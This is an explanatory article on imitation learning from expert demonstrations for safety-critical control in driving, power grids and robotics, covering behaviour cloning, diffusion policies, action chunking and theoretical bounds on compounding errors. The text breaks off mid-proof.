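# Learning from human expert demonstrations in safety-critical decisions: data needs, failures and comparison with prompted language models

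## What expert demonstrations are and why safety-critical systems use them

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of an expert doing it. The expert may be a driver, a pilot, a surgeon or another computer program, and each record pairs sensor readings with the action the expert then took. Researchers have applied the approach to cars, helicopters, surgical robots and electricity grids. In these settings a wrong action can injure someone or leave a region without power, so engineers would rather start from what experts already do than let a machine learn by trial and error.

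### The basic terms, at a pedestrian crossing

A driver travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) notices a person waiting at the kerb beside a pedestrian crossing 45 metres ahead. The *state* is the complete situation, including the positions and speeds of the car and everyone near it, the grip of the road, and whether the person intends to cross. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the decision maker. A camera picks up the person but not their intention, and a parked van may hide a second pedestrian. The *action* is what the driver does with the pedals and steering wheel at that moment.

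A *policy* is a rule that maps an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The notation π(a | o) means the probability of taking action a after observation o. For a good driver, π(brake | o) is close to 1 when o shows a pedestrian stepping off the kerb and close to 0 when the road is empty.

If the driver brakes evenly at 2.5 m/s², the car stops at the crossing after six seconds. A system that decides ten times a second makes 60 decisions in that time, and this number of decisions in one run of the task is the *horizon*. A *demonstration* is the record of one such run:

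τ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o₆₀, a₆₀)

Many papers use states in place of the observations in this formula. For example, *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) defines a demonstration as a sequence of states and expert actions. This substitution causes no problems unless the driver sees something that the camera misses.

The last term is *reward*, a number that scores each step. A designer might give the car a small penalty for every second of delay and an enormous one for touching a pedestrian. Reinforcement learning (RL) searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total, which van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, write as

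E [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r is the reward for action aₜ in state sₜ, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A demonstration normally contains no rewards. The driver stops, and nobody writes down how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance was worth.

### Why safety-critical work favours demonstrations

A decision is safety-critical when a wrong choice can cause serious, irreversible harm. On a power grid, a mistake can quickly lead to such harm. In Grid2Op, the grid simulator that most researchers in the field use, a line that stays above its capacity for three consecutive five-minute steps disconnects. Its power then shifts to the remaining lines and may overload them too, and the run can end in a blackout. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue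 its original plan. Even harmless attempts use up equipment, energy and supervisors' time.

This rules out trial and error on the real system, at least in its basic form. The rarity of serious accidents makes the problem worse. If one in every million approaches to a crossing ended with an injured pedestrian, a system that learned only from its own mistakes would need a million approaches, on average, for each injury it could learn from.

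Demonstrations add little risk, because experts do the job anyway and only need to be recorded. They also spare the designer from writing a reward function, which is hard. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a motorway driver trades off: following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, speed, a mild preference for the middle lane and a dislike of frequent lane changes. Both could drive, but neither believed they could confidently state how much weight each factor should get. Grid researchers have had the same trouble, and the systems that van der Sar and colleagues reviewed use different rewards for the same job. One gives −300 for an action that ends in grid failure, −10 for an illegal action and +500 for a completed run. Another gives −1 and −0.5 for those two kinds of bad action and otherwise scores the energy lost in transmission.

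One drawback of expert demonstrations is that competent experts rarely get into dangerous situations, so their records contain few examples of them to learn from. If an accident happens once in a million approaches to the crossing, ten thousand recorded approaches would have about a 1% chance of including one. Near misses may be scarce as well.

Engineers can use demonstrations in several ways. *Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from each observation. At the crossing, the car brakes because drivers braked when they saw a similar view. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers the reward that the expert seems to pursue, then chooses actions that score well on it. With IRL, the car brakes because the inferred reward heavily penalises passing close to people. Prompting a language model leaves its weights unchanged. Someone writes instructions into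 the model's input or, in *in-context imitation*, places a few demonstrations there and asks the model to act likewise. The model's answer therefore depends on the prompt and on what it learned about crossings in earlier training.

### Human experts and algorithmic experts

Gawas and colleagues use "expert" for any source of demonstrations, whether a human decision maker, a rule of thumb or an exact optimisation program. Anyone reading the results needs to know which kind was used. In power grids, the expert is usually a program.

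Van der Sar and colleagues reviewed 22 systems that control simulated transmission grids. Eight of them use imitation learning, always behaviour cloning, and the expert they copy is a greedy search program or an extended version of one. Five of the eight use imitation only to pre-train the system before reinforcement learning. Human judgement enters through hand-written rules instead and, in one system, through 30 extra actions that the French grid operator RTE selected.

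*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2025) describes such an expert. The simulated grid has 118 substations and 186 lines, and each run covers one week in 2,016 five-minute steps. The expert program does nothing until some line carries more than 90% of its capacity. It then simulates every available switching action one step ahead and picks the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.

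A program of this kind scores the options it rejects as well as the one it takes. No human record contains such scores; when a driver brakes, for example, the record doesn't show how well swerving would have worked. Hassouna and colleagues turn the program's scores into training targets. If action a would leave a peak load of ρ (1 means full capacity), its effectiveness is e = 1 − ρ, and its target probability is proportional to exp(e/0.01). An action that leaves the peak at 85% gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that leaves it at 86%, and about 22,000 times the weight of one that leaves it at 95%. Training on these targets therefore teaches the learner that the 85% and 86% actions are nearly equal.

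The resulting system performed 17% better than the expert it learned from, a search program that looked only five minutes ahead and judged each action by a single line. The learned network only ranked the actions. The system then simulated them in that order and carried out the first that brought the peak below 90%. Because the expert was a search program, the 17% margin does not show how the system would compare with an experienced operator.

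Researchers imitate human experts to capture a skill that nobody can write down, whereas they imitate an algorithm, which is already written down, usually because it is slow. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2024) describes a network trained on two rule-based programs, a greedy one and one that also guards against the loss of any single line. The network alone did slightly worse than the programs, but with a small amount of extra simulation it matched them while using much less computation.

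When the expert is a program, it can also have information that no human expert would have. In a simulated task of assigning patients to physicians, Gawas and colleagues tried an expert program that had full information about which patients would arrive later. Policies that learned from it did worse than policies that learned from an expert that had to plan under uncertainty, presumably because the first expert's choices depended on information that the learner would never have. Human experts also have private knowledge, though of other kinds.

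### Two kinds of shift and two kinds of test

Supervised learning works best when the situations a model meets in use resemble those in its training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the two, and it can result from the model's own actions or from changes in the world.

*Policy-induced shift* comes from the learner's own errors. In the crossing example, if every recorded driver braked at 2.5 m/s², they would all have slowed to 31 km/h by fifteen metres from the crossing. A policy that brakes at 2.0 m/s² reaches the same point at 37 km/h, a combination of speed and distance that appears nowhere in the records. It must now brake at 3.5 m/s² to stop in time, which no demonstration shows either. Van der Sar and colleagues describe the same danger on grids, where a small deviation from the expert leads to an unfamiliar situation and the policy makes further mistakes that can end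 in catastrophic failure.

*External shift* comes from a change in the world. For example, a driving policy trained only on summer records may encounter snow, or a garage may fit the car with a different camera. Even a policy that matched the summer drivers exactly could still slide through a crossing in the snow. Power grids are changing more slowly. Van der Sar and colleagues cite projections that Dutch energy consumption will grow by 30% between 2024 and 2033 while the share of controllable sources falls by about 40%, so an operator's logs from a few years ago describe a network that behaved differently.

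An evaluation can miss policy-induced shift if it doesn't let the policy act. An *open-loop test* feeds the policy recorded observations and compares its predicted actions with the recorded ones, but the predictions never move the car. In the braking example, this test would show an error of 0.5 m/s² on each of the 60 frames, which looks tolerable, and every new frame would show the car where the expert's braking had put it. A *closed-loop test* lets the policy act, in simulation or on a real road, and scores the results. If the same policy never makes up its braking shortfall in this test, the car enters the crossing at 24 km/h.

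*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a study in a widely used driving simulator, treats low error on recorded driving as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a policy can drive. It is hard to dispute that low error is insufficient, but it may not be necessary where several actions work equally well. Hassouna and colleagues report that de Jong and colleagues found their network sometimes confused grid actions that were hard to tell apart in the given situation. An open-loop test counts each such confusion as an error even if the grid would have fared just as well. Open-loop results can therefore overstate or understate a policy's performance, and overstatement is the main concern for safety.

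### From ALVINN to the present

Recovering from one's own errors has been a problem in imitation learning almost since the field began. Dean Pomerleau's 1988 paper *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the calculated curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. The network did not learn from a human driver, although accounts of imitation learning often start with this system. After training, it drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. The paper proposed learning from a human driver as a next step, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough because the network must also learn to return to the centre after a mistake.

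Pomerleau took that step two years later in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the network learned to predict the steering direction from the camera image. Since the person kept to the middle of the road, the recordings contained no examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau therefore used software to make 14 more images from each original, shifting and rotating it as if the van were off-centre or at an angle, and adjusting the steering direction to match. The networks went on to drive at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in the training run. However, each network could handle only one type of road, for up to half a mile, until it reached a dead end or a difficult intersection.

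Next, in *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged people flying a simulated aircraft and turned the logs into an autopilot. Bain and Sammut (2001) report in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that three people each flew a fixed plan 30 times, from take-off to landing, which produced about 90,000 recorded events. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each person because pilots fly the same plan in different ways. They split the flight into seven stages and used one decision tree per control in each stage.

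They also had to decide which instrument reading to pair with each action. A pilot reacts to what the instruments showed a second or more earlier, or to what the pilot expects them to show soon, so the simultaneous reading would have been the wrong one. The team used an earlier reading and had to guess the delay. The finished autopilots flew more smoothly than the pilots they learned from, because the learning program had removed inconsistent corrections. But Bain and Sammut write that a clone "can fail entirely" outside the range of its training data, which they attribute to it having rules for what to do in each situation but no representation of the goal.

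Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper proposed learning the expert's goal, and Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) later tested the idea on helicopters in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*. A skilled pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team typically kept the best five flights. No single flight was perfect, but the flaws differed, so the team could estimate the path the pilot had been trying to fly. A controller then worked out the stick movements needed to follow that path, using a model of how the helicopter responds that the team had also fitted to data from the pilot's flights. The helicopters performed flips, rolls and unpowered landings as well as the pilot did, and often better.

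Current work applies the same ideas to far more data and larger models. The 2026 CARLA study still uses behaviour cloning, and examines how a policy's driving changes as the demonstrations cover more kinds of route. Grid research is still done largely in simulation, with programs supplying the demonstrations. In robotics, Gao and colleagues describe models that connect camera images and written instructions directly to a robot's movements, and are trained partly on demonstrations from many different robots. These models start with far more general knowledge than a network trained on five minutes of driving. Gao and colleagues say one open problem is still that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes.

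## Copying the expert's actions

Most current systems that learn from demonstrations use behaviour cloning, as Pomerleau's van did.

### The procedure and its losses

Engineers first record an expert and cut the demonstrations into N pairs of observation and action, (oᵢ, aᵢ). They then choose a model π_θ, usually a neural network with adjustable weights θ, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction lies from the recorded action. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small:

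L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

The weights stay fixed at deployment. The model receives a live observation and outputs an action, the car carries it out, and the next observation arrives. The formula does not include the consequences of an action, and shuffling the pairs into a random order would leave L unchanged.

For a continuous action such as braking, the usual loss is squared error, ℓ = (π_θ(o) − a)². Suppose three drivers with the same view of a crossing braked at 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 m/s². Their mean, 2.5 m/s², minimizes the squared error and is a sensible way to brake.

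The more general choice is negative log-likelihood, ℓ = −log π_θ(a | o). Here the model outputs probabilities, and the loss is small if it gave a high probability to what the expert did. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Squared error is a special case. If π_θ is a bell curve of fixed width σ centred on a prediction μ, then

−log π_θ(a | o) = (a − μ)² / 2σ² + constant

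Using squared error means assuming that the expert has one intended action for each observation, and that the recorded actions scatter symmetrically around it by the same amount for every observation. Using negative log-likelihood means assuming only that the chosen family of distributions can describe the expert's actions. With either loss, the model can learn only what can be predicted from the observation, and training treats every recorded action as correct.

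### The fork in the road

A road forks around a barrier. Half the recorded drivers steer 20° to the left (−20) and half steer 20° to the right (+20), and nothing in the view shows which way a driver will go. A prediction p has an expected squared error of

½(p + 20)² + ½(p − 20)² = p² + 400

The expected loss is lowest at p = 0, which sends the car straight into the barrier. Steering left, as half the experts did, has an expected loss of 800, twice the loss at p = 0. More data would not help, because the mean action of a million evenly split drivers is the same as that of ten.

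Letting the model also predict the width of the bell curve does not solve the problem. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (2023) points out that the learned mean is still the average action. At the fork, the fitted curve has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of 20°, so straight ahead remains the most likely action, and about 38% of random draws fall within 10° of it.

Engineers can remove this ambiguity by adding a command such as "turn left" to the observation, but someone must label the recorded turns. A route command also does not resolve other ambiguities, such as whether to overtake a cyclist now or wait.

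But real networks do not always average the expert's actions. Machado and Antonelo (2026), in *Diffusion-2BC*, recorded a program driving 34 routes through a simulated town and hid the intended route from the learner. The policy they trained with squared error took the same path each time they restarted it from the same place. They note that a finite network may settle on one branch instead of the mean.

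### Representing several choices and picking one

One remedy is to divide the steering range into bins and have the model output a probability for each, much as a language model does for the next word. At the fork, negative log-likelihood is lowest when the model assigns 0.5 to the left bin, 0.5 to the right bin and 0 to straight ahead. The policy then samples a bin from these probabilities or takes the most probable one.

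Dividing control values into bins reduces precision, and using a separate set of bins for each control ignores how the controls depend on each other. If half the drivers take the left branch slowly and half take the right branch fast, separate bins for steering and speed would send the car left at high speed a quarter of the time. Using one bin for every combination of values avoids this, but each added control multiplies the number of bins.

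Diffusion policies keep the actions continuous. During training, the computer mixes a recorded action a₀ with random noise ε. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives the standard formula:

aₖ = √ᾱₖ · a₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

where ᾱₖ is close to 1 for light noise and close to 0 for heavy noise. The network receives the observation, the noisy action and the noise level k, and learns to predict ε. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in small steps until an action remains.

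The network can still settle on one road, even though it learns to predict the noise by squared error, which favors averages. With left coded as −1 and right as +1, the best guess at the clean action from a noisy value x is tanh(√ᾱ · x / (1 − ᾱ)). If x is −0.3, this gives −0.1 under heavy noise (ᾱ = 0.1) and −0.99 under light noise (ᾱ = 0.9). The early guesses lie near the middle, and the later ones move onto one of the two roads, with the random noise helping to determine which.

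Flow matching achieves a similar result more directly. It draws a straight line from a noise sample z to a recorded action a, with points xₜ = (1 − t)z + ta, and trains the network to predict the velocity a − z along it. After training, the policy follows the predicted velocity from noise at t = 0 to an action at t = 1.

Machado and Antonelo trained a diffusion policy and a squared-error policy on 20 episodes of a car-racing game driven by a person. The diffusion policy reached expert level on 41% of its test runs, and the squared-error policy on none. On the town routes, where the expert was a program, the squared-error policy did better than the plain diffusion policy. At their best points in training, the squared-error policy averaged 125 distance units before a run ended, and the plain diffusion policy averaged 52. A diffusion policy also trained with a squared-error objective averaged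 305.

These policies may work for reasons other than their ability to represent several choices. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow matching with squared-error regression on 28 robotics benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. Flow matching beat regression by more than 5% on only a few tasks, mostly ones that demand high precision. The team also replaced the flow policies' random draws with the average of 64 draws. If the policies had been choosing between distinct actions, averaging should have sharply reduced success, but success on a block-pushing task fell only from 97% to 95%.

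Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, found that a policy can lose a valid option during training even when the demonstrations include it. Their simulated robot had to turn a T-shaped block by 180°, and clockwise and anticlockwise were equally good. Every training batch contained each demonstration and its mirror image, but each of ten trained policies strongly preferred one direction, which accounted for 97.6% of runs on average. The preferred direction varied between policies. A denoiser calculated directly from the demonstrations produced both directions about equally, so the preference arose in what the network learned. The team recovered much of the missing behaviour by pairing each action with nearby noise during training.

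Pan and colleagues argue that a controller needs only one good action, which is true at a fork where both roads are open. But a policy that has lost the option of turning right has no alternative when a fallen tree blocks the left road.

### Action chunking

A policy that draws a new choice at every step can also reverse an earlier choice. If the view at the fork stayed ambiguous for one second, a policy making ten independent draws would have a 1 in 512 chance of choosing the same road every time. The first move to the left usually changes the view and breaks the tie, but not always. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that jittered between two ways of pushing a block until time ran out.

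With action chunking, the model predicts the next H actions from one observation, π_θ(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁ | oₜ). The robot carries out the first n of them before taking its next observation. At a fork, one sample of a ten-action chunk chooses the branch for all ten actions.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Success averaged 68.9% when policies predicted single actions and 89.2% when they predicted chunks of several consecutive actions. Part of the improvement comes from how chunks handle pauses in the demonstrations. In one task, the demonstrators stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to check their grip. The scene barely changes during such a pause, so a policy given only the current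 observation has no way to determine how long it has already waited. A chunk can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows.

Carrying out actions in chunks slows the policy's reactions. Zeng and colleagues report that leading systems carry out 0.5 to 1 second of actions between observations. If a child steps out just after an observation, a car travelling at 15 m/s with a one-second chunk covers 15 metres before the policy can respond. Hard braking at 7.5 m/s² takes another 15 metres, so the chunk doubles the stopping distance. Computing time adds to the delay. On Machado and Antonelo's hardware, 100 decisions took 32 seconds with diffusion and 5 seconds with direct regression.

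Zeng and colleagues tested whether robots need to accept this drawback. With human demonstrations and a policy that received only the two latest frames, the robot succeeded most often when it carried out a moderate number of actions before looking again. When the expert was a program that used only information available to the policy, looking after every action worked best. Giving the policy a longer history had a similar effect. On a furniture-assembly task with 200 human demonstrations, the best number of actions between observations fell from six to one or two once the policy received 16 or more past frames. The advantage carried over to a real robot that tips a single pill out of a bottle and must stop as soon as the pill falls.

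Lazzati and colleagues found another substitute for chunks, a policy that chose a new action at every step but from an observation several steps old. It succeeded on 94.0% of the same 90 tasks. Because this policy always reacts late, its success suggests that late reactions seldom matter in these tasks. Late reactions can be fatal on a road, so results from tabletop robots are a poor guide to how long a car's chunks should be.

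Some newer methods take a new observation at every step but keep the new plan close to the previous one. *Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026), for instance, starts each new prediction from a noisy version of the previous plan. Zeng and colleagues object that tying new actions to old ones also slows the response. Frequent observations are of little use if the policy cannot correct its own errors. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small action errors and found that replanning did not reliably shrink them.

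### Waymo's motion tokens

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a research model from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States. The model treats driving as a sequence of tokens and was trained on recordings of human safety drivers. Its input is a processed description of the scene instead of raw camera images. This description contains the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of each road user over the past five seconds. An encoder network condenses this into a set of vectors. A decoder network then predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once, one of which may be the Waymo car.

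The tokens follow the design in *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023). Each token describes one road user's movement over half a second, so 11 seconds for eight road users take 176 tokens. MotionLM allows 13 values along each of two axes, for a vocabulary of 13 × 13 = 169 tokens. The values record changes in movement, and zero means "move as far as in the last step". A car at a steady 15 m/s covers 7.5 metres in each step, so its values are all zero. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², each step is about 0.6 metres shorter than the last.

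The model generates the tokens in order of time. With S for the scene and Aₜ for the tokens of all road users at step t, the probability of a whole future is

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = Πₜ Πₘ p(aₜᵐ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

where m runs over the road users. Each road user's token depends on everyone's earlier tokens but not on what the others do in the same half-second. Seff and colleagues justify this by human reaction time, since drivers generally need at least 500 milliseconds to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes.

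Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded tokens, so it is behaviour cloning in which each action is a token from a large vocabulary. At each step the model receives the recorded earlier tokens rather than its own.

To drive in simulation, Baniodeh and colleagues trained the model further to plan only for the Waymo car and gave it the intended route. The model generates 128 possible plans ten times a second, and a selection rule picks the one with the smallest average distance to all the others, adjusted by a bonus for progress along the route. Suppose the route did not specify which way to go at the fork, 80 plans went left, 48 went right, and the two groups lay 20 metres apart. Ignoring the bonus, a left plan would score 48/128 × 20 = 7.5 metres and a right plan 12.5, so the car would go left, whereas averaging the plans would have sent it towards the barrier.

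The car follows only the first 0.1 seconds of the chosen plan before the model plans again. The model can therefore predict far ahead and still react quickly, but it must generate 128 plans for every 0.1 seconds of driving.

### Why a low prediction error does not show that a policy is safe

The average loss gives every recorded frame the same weight. Suppose 100 of 100,000 driving frames show the driver braking at 5 m/s² for a pedestrian. Policy A copies the driver perfectly in every other frame but never brakes for the pedestrian, so its mean squared error is 25 × 0.001 = 0.025. Policy B brakes correctly but is off by 0.2 m/s² in ordinary traffic, which gives an error of 0.04. Policy A therefore scores better, even though it hits the pedestrian. Giving the 100 frames enough extra weight would reverse the ranking, provided someone can identify them.

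Comparisons of real driving systems also give little reason to trust prediction error alone. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven systems. The one with the smallest distance between predicted and recorded paths had the second-worst driving score in simulation. Overall, systems with lower error tended to score higher (rank correlation −0.36), but seven systems are too few to tell whether this link is real or due to chance. A composite open-loop score that accounts for collisions, staying on the road and progress matched the simulation scores much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. However, the simulator also penalises slow driving, and the collision component alone had a correlation of only 0.45.

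Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures in simulation fell as prediction loss fell. They compared models of the same design at different scales, so the loss may be a fair guide to progress within a single model family. Their finding does not establish how low the loss must be for a model to be safe.

The loss also covers only situations that the expert's driving produced. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple network matched the best prediction errors on a standard set of recorded drives, using only the car's speed and acceleration and no information about the road or traffic. This presumably works because, in most frames that show braking, the human driver has already begun to slow down, and a car that is slowing usually continues to slow. The network lacks this cue when it drives, because no human starts the braking.

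## How small errors compound

No cloned policy matches its expert exactly, and each mismatch changes what the policy observes next. The damage depends largely on whether the policy, or the physics of the system, then returns the system to a normal state. Depending on the assumptions, the calculated damage ranges from not growing with the length of the task to growing exponentially with it.

### The quadratic bound

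Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from imitation errors can grow with the square of the horizon T, the number of decisions in a run. Each step receives a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might mean that the car is off the road. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations in the expert's runs.

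Until its first wrong action, the policy has done what the expert would have done, so it meets the same situations. The chance that it goes wrong somewhere in the run is therefore at most Tε. In the worst case it never recovers and pays a cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. Multiplying the two gives

extra cost ≤ Tε × T = T²ε

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the effect with a policy that has the same chance ε of a slip at every step and is lost after the first one. A first slip at step t has probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ and ruins T − t + 1 steps, so the expected number of lost steps is

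Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1)

If the policy has a 0.1% chance of a slip at each step and cannot recover from one, it loses about 4.9 out of 100 steps on average. If each slip affected only the step on which it happened, the average loss would be 0.1 steps. Over 200 steps, the two figures are 18.8 and 0.2, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the loss when the policy cannot recover. The growth eventually levels off because a run cannot lose more steps than it has. On a ten-minute drive with 6,000 decisions, the policy without recovery would lose about 5,000 of them on average.

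For the 100-step case, the general bound is 10 lost steps, about twice the exact figure. The bound is higher because it must also cover runs where errors cluster at the start, when each error loses the most steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example of the same growth in sequence prediction, where a model predicts each output from the one before. In training the previous output is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction. If the outputs are yes or no and each mistake inverts all later outputs until the next mistake, an error rate of 0.1% produces about 4.7 wrong outputs in a sequence of 100. A language model can also be misled by its own earlier replies.

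Ross and colleagues show that if an expert who took over after one wrong action could recover at an extra cost of at most u, the policy's extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, the policy in the example would lose at most 0.5 steps in 100.

However, ε in this formula is the error rate in the situations that the policy itself reaches, which can be high even when the error rate on the expert's runs is low. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by asking the expert what to do in those situations.

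### When the quadratic cost is unavoidable

An upper bound on the loss does not show whether a better learner could avoid it. Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which a policy with error rate ε incurs the quadratic loss, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning makes no errors on that example after a single demonstration. They therefore looked for tasks that are hard for every learner.

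For any learner, there is provably a task with |S| possible states and T steps on which N demonstrations leave an expected loss at least on the order of |S|T²/N. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate when the expert always takes the same action in the same state, so no other method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. If such a task becomes twice as long, it takes about four times as many demonstrations to keep the expected loss the same.

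The learner has to guess in states that no demonstration includes, because it does not know what the expert would do there or where each action leads. With |S| states and N demonstrations, the chance of meeting such a state at any given step is of the order of |S|/N. This can happen at any of the T steps in a run, and in the hardest tasks a wrong guess ruins all the steps that remain, so the expected loss is of the order of |S|T²/N.

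The same lower bound holds even if the learner can query the expert during N runs of its own. This is consistent with the linear bound of Ross and colleagues, because u can be as large as T when the learner cannot recover from mistakes. Expert corrections help when recovery is possible.

Knowing the system's dynamics also helps. If the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, as with a perfect simulator, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm reduces the loss to the order of |S|T^1.5/N or better for a deterministic expert. For 100 steps, that is a tenfold improvement, ignoring constants. Even with this knowledge, no learner can get below the order of |S|T/N on every task.

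These formulas treat all states as unrelated. Two camera images are almost never identical, so for a car |S| would be so large that the formula would give no useful estimate. Real policies work because they treat similar images alike, and theories that account for this can give more favourable results.

### Removing the horizon when actions are discrete

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that training with negative log-likelihood (log-loss) can remove the dependence on the horizon. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) explains that the proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. The log-losses within a run add up to −log of the probability that the policy reproduces the entire run, so a small total means the policy will probably not deviate at any step.

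A simplified version shows why the horizon drops out. Suppose the learner chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and discards any that disagrees with a demonstration. A candidate that would deviate from the expert somewhere in a fraction p of runs remains after N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. After 1,000 demonstrations, the chance that any candidate with p above 1.7% remains is below 5%.

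This calculation does not depend on the number of steps, T. A longer run gives the policy more chances to go wrong, but a longer demonstration also gives the learner more chances to detect a bad candidate policy. If the loss is measured only by whether a run ends in a crash, T has no effect on it. If it is measured by the number of lost steps, it grows in proportion to T, because a deviation can still ruin the rest of the run.

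The result assumes, among other things, that a single rule covers every step. Rajaraman and colleagues let the expert follow a different rule at each step, so a longer task contains more to learn and the factor of T² returns.

Another assumption is that the expert's policy is among the candidates the learner can choose from. If the driver reacts to a siren and the learner has no microphone, no candidate can match the driver. Some error rate ε then remains however many demonstrations the learner receives, and the quadratic bound applies again. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive methods for this case, in which the learner runs its own policy during training and so trains on the situations it will meet.

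The remaining assumption is that the policy can match the expert's actions exactly. This is reasonable for a chess move or a switch on a power grid, but not for steering or braking.

### Growth with continuous actions

A policy that brakes at 2.49 m/s² when the driver braked at 2.50 has, strictly speaking, deviated from the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with curves of limited steepness. From n exact samples, a learner can estimate such a curve to within about 1/n, but it will almost never match the exact value at a new point. Its error rate ε is then 1, which makes the quadratic bound useless. The consequences depend on the size of each error and how much it grows or shrinks as the system runs.

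Suppose a car is 1 cm off the expert's path and the deviation grows by 10% a step. After 50 steps, the car is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 cm off. If the deviation shrank by 10% a step instead, the car would be about 0.05 mm off. A policy that adds a new 1 cm error at every step would end up almost 12 metres off in the growing case, but never more than 10 cm off in the shrinking one. Better training does little to offset exponential growth, since with half the initial error the car takes only about seven more steps to reach the same deviation.

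Engineers call a system stable if deviations fade. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this idea. Take two copies of a system that start in states x₁ and x′₁ and receive actions uₖ and u′ₖ. The system is exponentially stable if

‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖

where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. With ρ = 0.9, the effect of any one wrong action falls by 10% a step.

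Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small imitation errors can be harmful even in a stable system. In their family of tasks, the system is stable both when left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert is deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the state. A learner can imitate the expert with a small error on the expert's own runs. But for any method that produces a "simple" policy, there is a task in the family where the error when the policy controls the system is at least on the order of 1.05ᵀ times as large, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130.

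A policy is simple in this sense if it has no memory, varies smoothly with the state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. A network trained with squared error usually fits this description. The result also covers inverse reinforcement learning and other methods that use rewards, as long as they learn only from recorded data.

### The proof idea: two systems that look alike

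The proof relies on two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. Each has two coordinates, x and y. With one choice of the constants in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction, and with no action from anyone, the systems move as follows:

System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y and y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y

System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y and y′ = 0.2y

Both systems settle to zero on their own. In the recorded runs through this region, x is always zero, and the expert keeps it there by subtracting 0.6y at each step. The demonstrations are the same for both systems, so they can't be used to determine which one the learner controls.

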